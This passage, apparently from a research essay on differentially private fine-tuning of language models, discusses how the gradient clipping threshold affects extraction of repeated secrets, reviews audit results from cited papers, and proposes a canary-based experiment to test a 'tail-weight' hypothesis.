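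The threshold's effect on leakage should depend on how many copies of a secret are in the training data. Over 400 steps with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in one direction builds up to about $20C$. In three passes through the data, a secret with one copy contributes at most $3C$, so a higher threshold mostly adds noise. A secret with 20 copies can contribute $60C$, three times the noise, so raising the threshold would move the weights much further towards the secret than the noise is likely to move them away.

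The tail-weight hypothesis is that, at a fixed epsilon and similar accuracy, giving tail records a higher clipping threshold makes repeated secrets in them easier to extract. Ordinary records might leak less because their gradients would be smaller relative to the noise. The average extraction rate could then stay the same while the risk moved from ordinary records to tail records.

A higher threshold might also improve accuracy. According to the long-tail theory that Usynin and colleagues describe, a model may need to memorise rare examples to do well on similar ones it hasn't seen. Discriminative clipping, which gives the tail a higher threshold, was more accurate than DP-SGD on images, but the reported results don't show whether it leaked more. The extra noise that comes with a higher threshold could also reduce accuracy.

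*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing this on language models. It compares clipping rules using a score that rises with the overlap between a model's output and planted canaries. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, AdaClip scored lower than a fixed threshold on GPT-2 (24 against 48), Llama 1B (37 against 155) and Llama 3B (160 against 440), but not on Mistral 7B (1 against 0). The lower scores fit the idea that AdaClip reduces the influence of records whose gradients point in unusual directions.

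The scores look too erratic to support a firm conclusion. With another rule, DC-SGD, the score on Llama 1B fell from 138 to 30 when epsilon rose from 0.5 to 2, although the weaker privacy should allow more leakage. A lower score could also mean that a model learned less overall.

### What audits can detect

Privacy audits might seem a quicker way to compare thresholds. An auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses which canaries were included. If $\delta = 0$, each guess is right with probability at most

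$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1 + e^\varepsilon},$$

which is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 98% at $\varepsilon = 4$. The auditor's success therefore gives a lower limit on the true epsilon, and a limit above the stated value exposes an error in the privacy claim.

In worst-case audits, the threshold hardly matters when the noise scales with it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports a lower limit on epsilon of 6.68 at both $C = 1$ and $C = 10$, for training with a stated epsilon of 8. It attributes this to the fact that changing $C$ rescales the scores of included and excluded canaries by the same factor, which makes them no easier to tell apart.

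*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports tests on small networks with and without noise. In one set of runs at $\varepsilon = 8$, the lower limits on $\varepsilon$ were 0.54, 0.53 and 0.52 for thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2. Without noise, they were 1.52, 3.08 and 4.52. In the runs without noise, only the randomness of the starting weights hid the planted records, and it didn't scale with the threshold.

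The rescaling argument depends on a canary's gradient growing with the threshold $C$, but a real record's gradient stops growing once $C$ exceeds its length. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) reports that audits limited to gradients that real records can produce found less leakage at $C = 10$ than at $C = 0.1$ or $C = 1$. The paper attributes this to poor learning at $C = 10$, where accuracy on handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 1$ was 85.6%, compared with 97.2% at $C = 1$. A fair test of the threshold therefore has to compare models with similar accuracy.

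Audits can also miss differences in extraction. Hu and colleagues audited GPT-2 models trained with seven combinations of settings, using canaries that end in a token the model had never seen. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the rank correlation between the audited epsilon and memorisation of the Enron secrets was −0.13. The audit wasn't a good substitute for measuring extraction, although seven combinations with four runs each are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

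The audited epsilon tended to be higher when the model had learned its task better. Its rank correlation with the loss on new emails was −0.71. When the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003, memorisation increased, but the loss got worse and the audited epsilon fell. *Let's Ask Gauss* found that the learning rate had no substantial effect on its estimates, although that rate had the largest coefficient in Hu and colleagues' regression. Noor and colleagues found that strong membership scores didn't reliably identify which secrets could be extracted.

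One possible reason is that the audits compared losses on artificial canaries, while the Enron test searched for prompts that produced real repeated strings. Hu and colleagues also suggest that models with the same stated epsilon may have different true epsilons when an attacker sees only the final model. Better audits might reveal a closer relationship.

### A direct test

An experiment could test the tail-weight hypothesis by changing the threshold while keeping epsilon and accuracy the same.

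1. **Choose the thresholds.** Log every record's gradient length during a private pilot run. Set one threshold below nearly all the lengths and others at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. Keep logging during the main runs, because the lengths change with the threshold and the noise.
2. **Fix the privacy settings.** Use the same privacy unit, batch size, number of steps and noise multiplier in every run. Epsilon is then the same at every threshold.
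3. **Match the accuracy.** Try a wide range of learning rates at each threshold, and compare models with nearly the same loss on new text. Also compare the most accurate model at each threshold, since that is the one an engineer would probably use.
4. **Plant the secrets.** Put random nine-digit numbers in two kinds of record, one with short gradients and one with long gradients. Randomly assign each number to a kind of record and a number of copies, such as 1, 4, 16 or 64.
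5. **Measure extraction.** Prompt each model with the text before the number, sample many outputs, and compare the results with numbers left out of training. Report the extraction rate separately for each gradient length and number of copies.

The main comparison would be between thresholds, within each kind of record. Comparing the two kinds directly would be misleading, because the surrounding text could make a number easier or harder to extract regardless of clipping.

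The experiment also needs a setting in which private models leak something. Che and colleagues found no measurable memorisation in Pythia-410m at any epsilon from 0.05 to 16, even with eight copies of a canary. Without a privacy guarantee, the memorisation score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.55 for eight. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at $\varepsilon = 5$ with 50 copies. Any effect of the threshold would be more likely to show with secrets repeated hundreds of times, as in the Enron data, or with a much larger epsilon, though a result at a larger epsilon might not carry over to stricter privacy settings.

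Small differences would take many canaries to detect. Researchers would need about 1,100 canaries in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an extraction rate of 2% from one of 4%. They should spread the canaries over several training runs.

Adding runs with clipping but no noise, at the same thresholds, would separate the effects of clipping and noise. If the hypothesis is right, raising the threshold from below nearly all gradient lengths to their 99th percentile should increase extraction mainly for repeated secrets in records with long gradients. If extraction from those records stays the same or falls when the models are equally accurate, engineers could choose the threshold for accuracy without making unusual records easier to extract.
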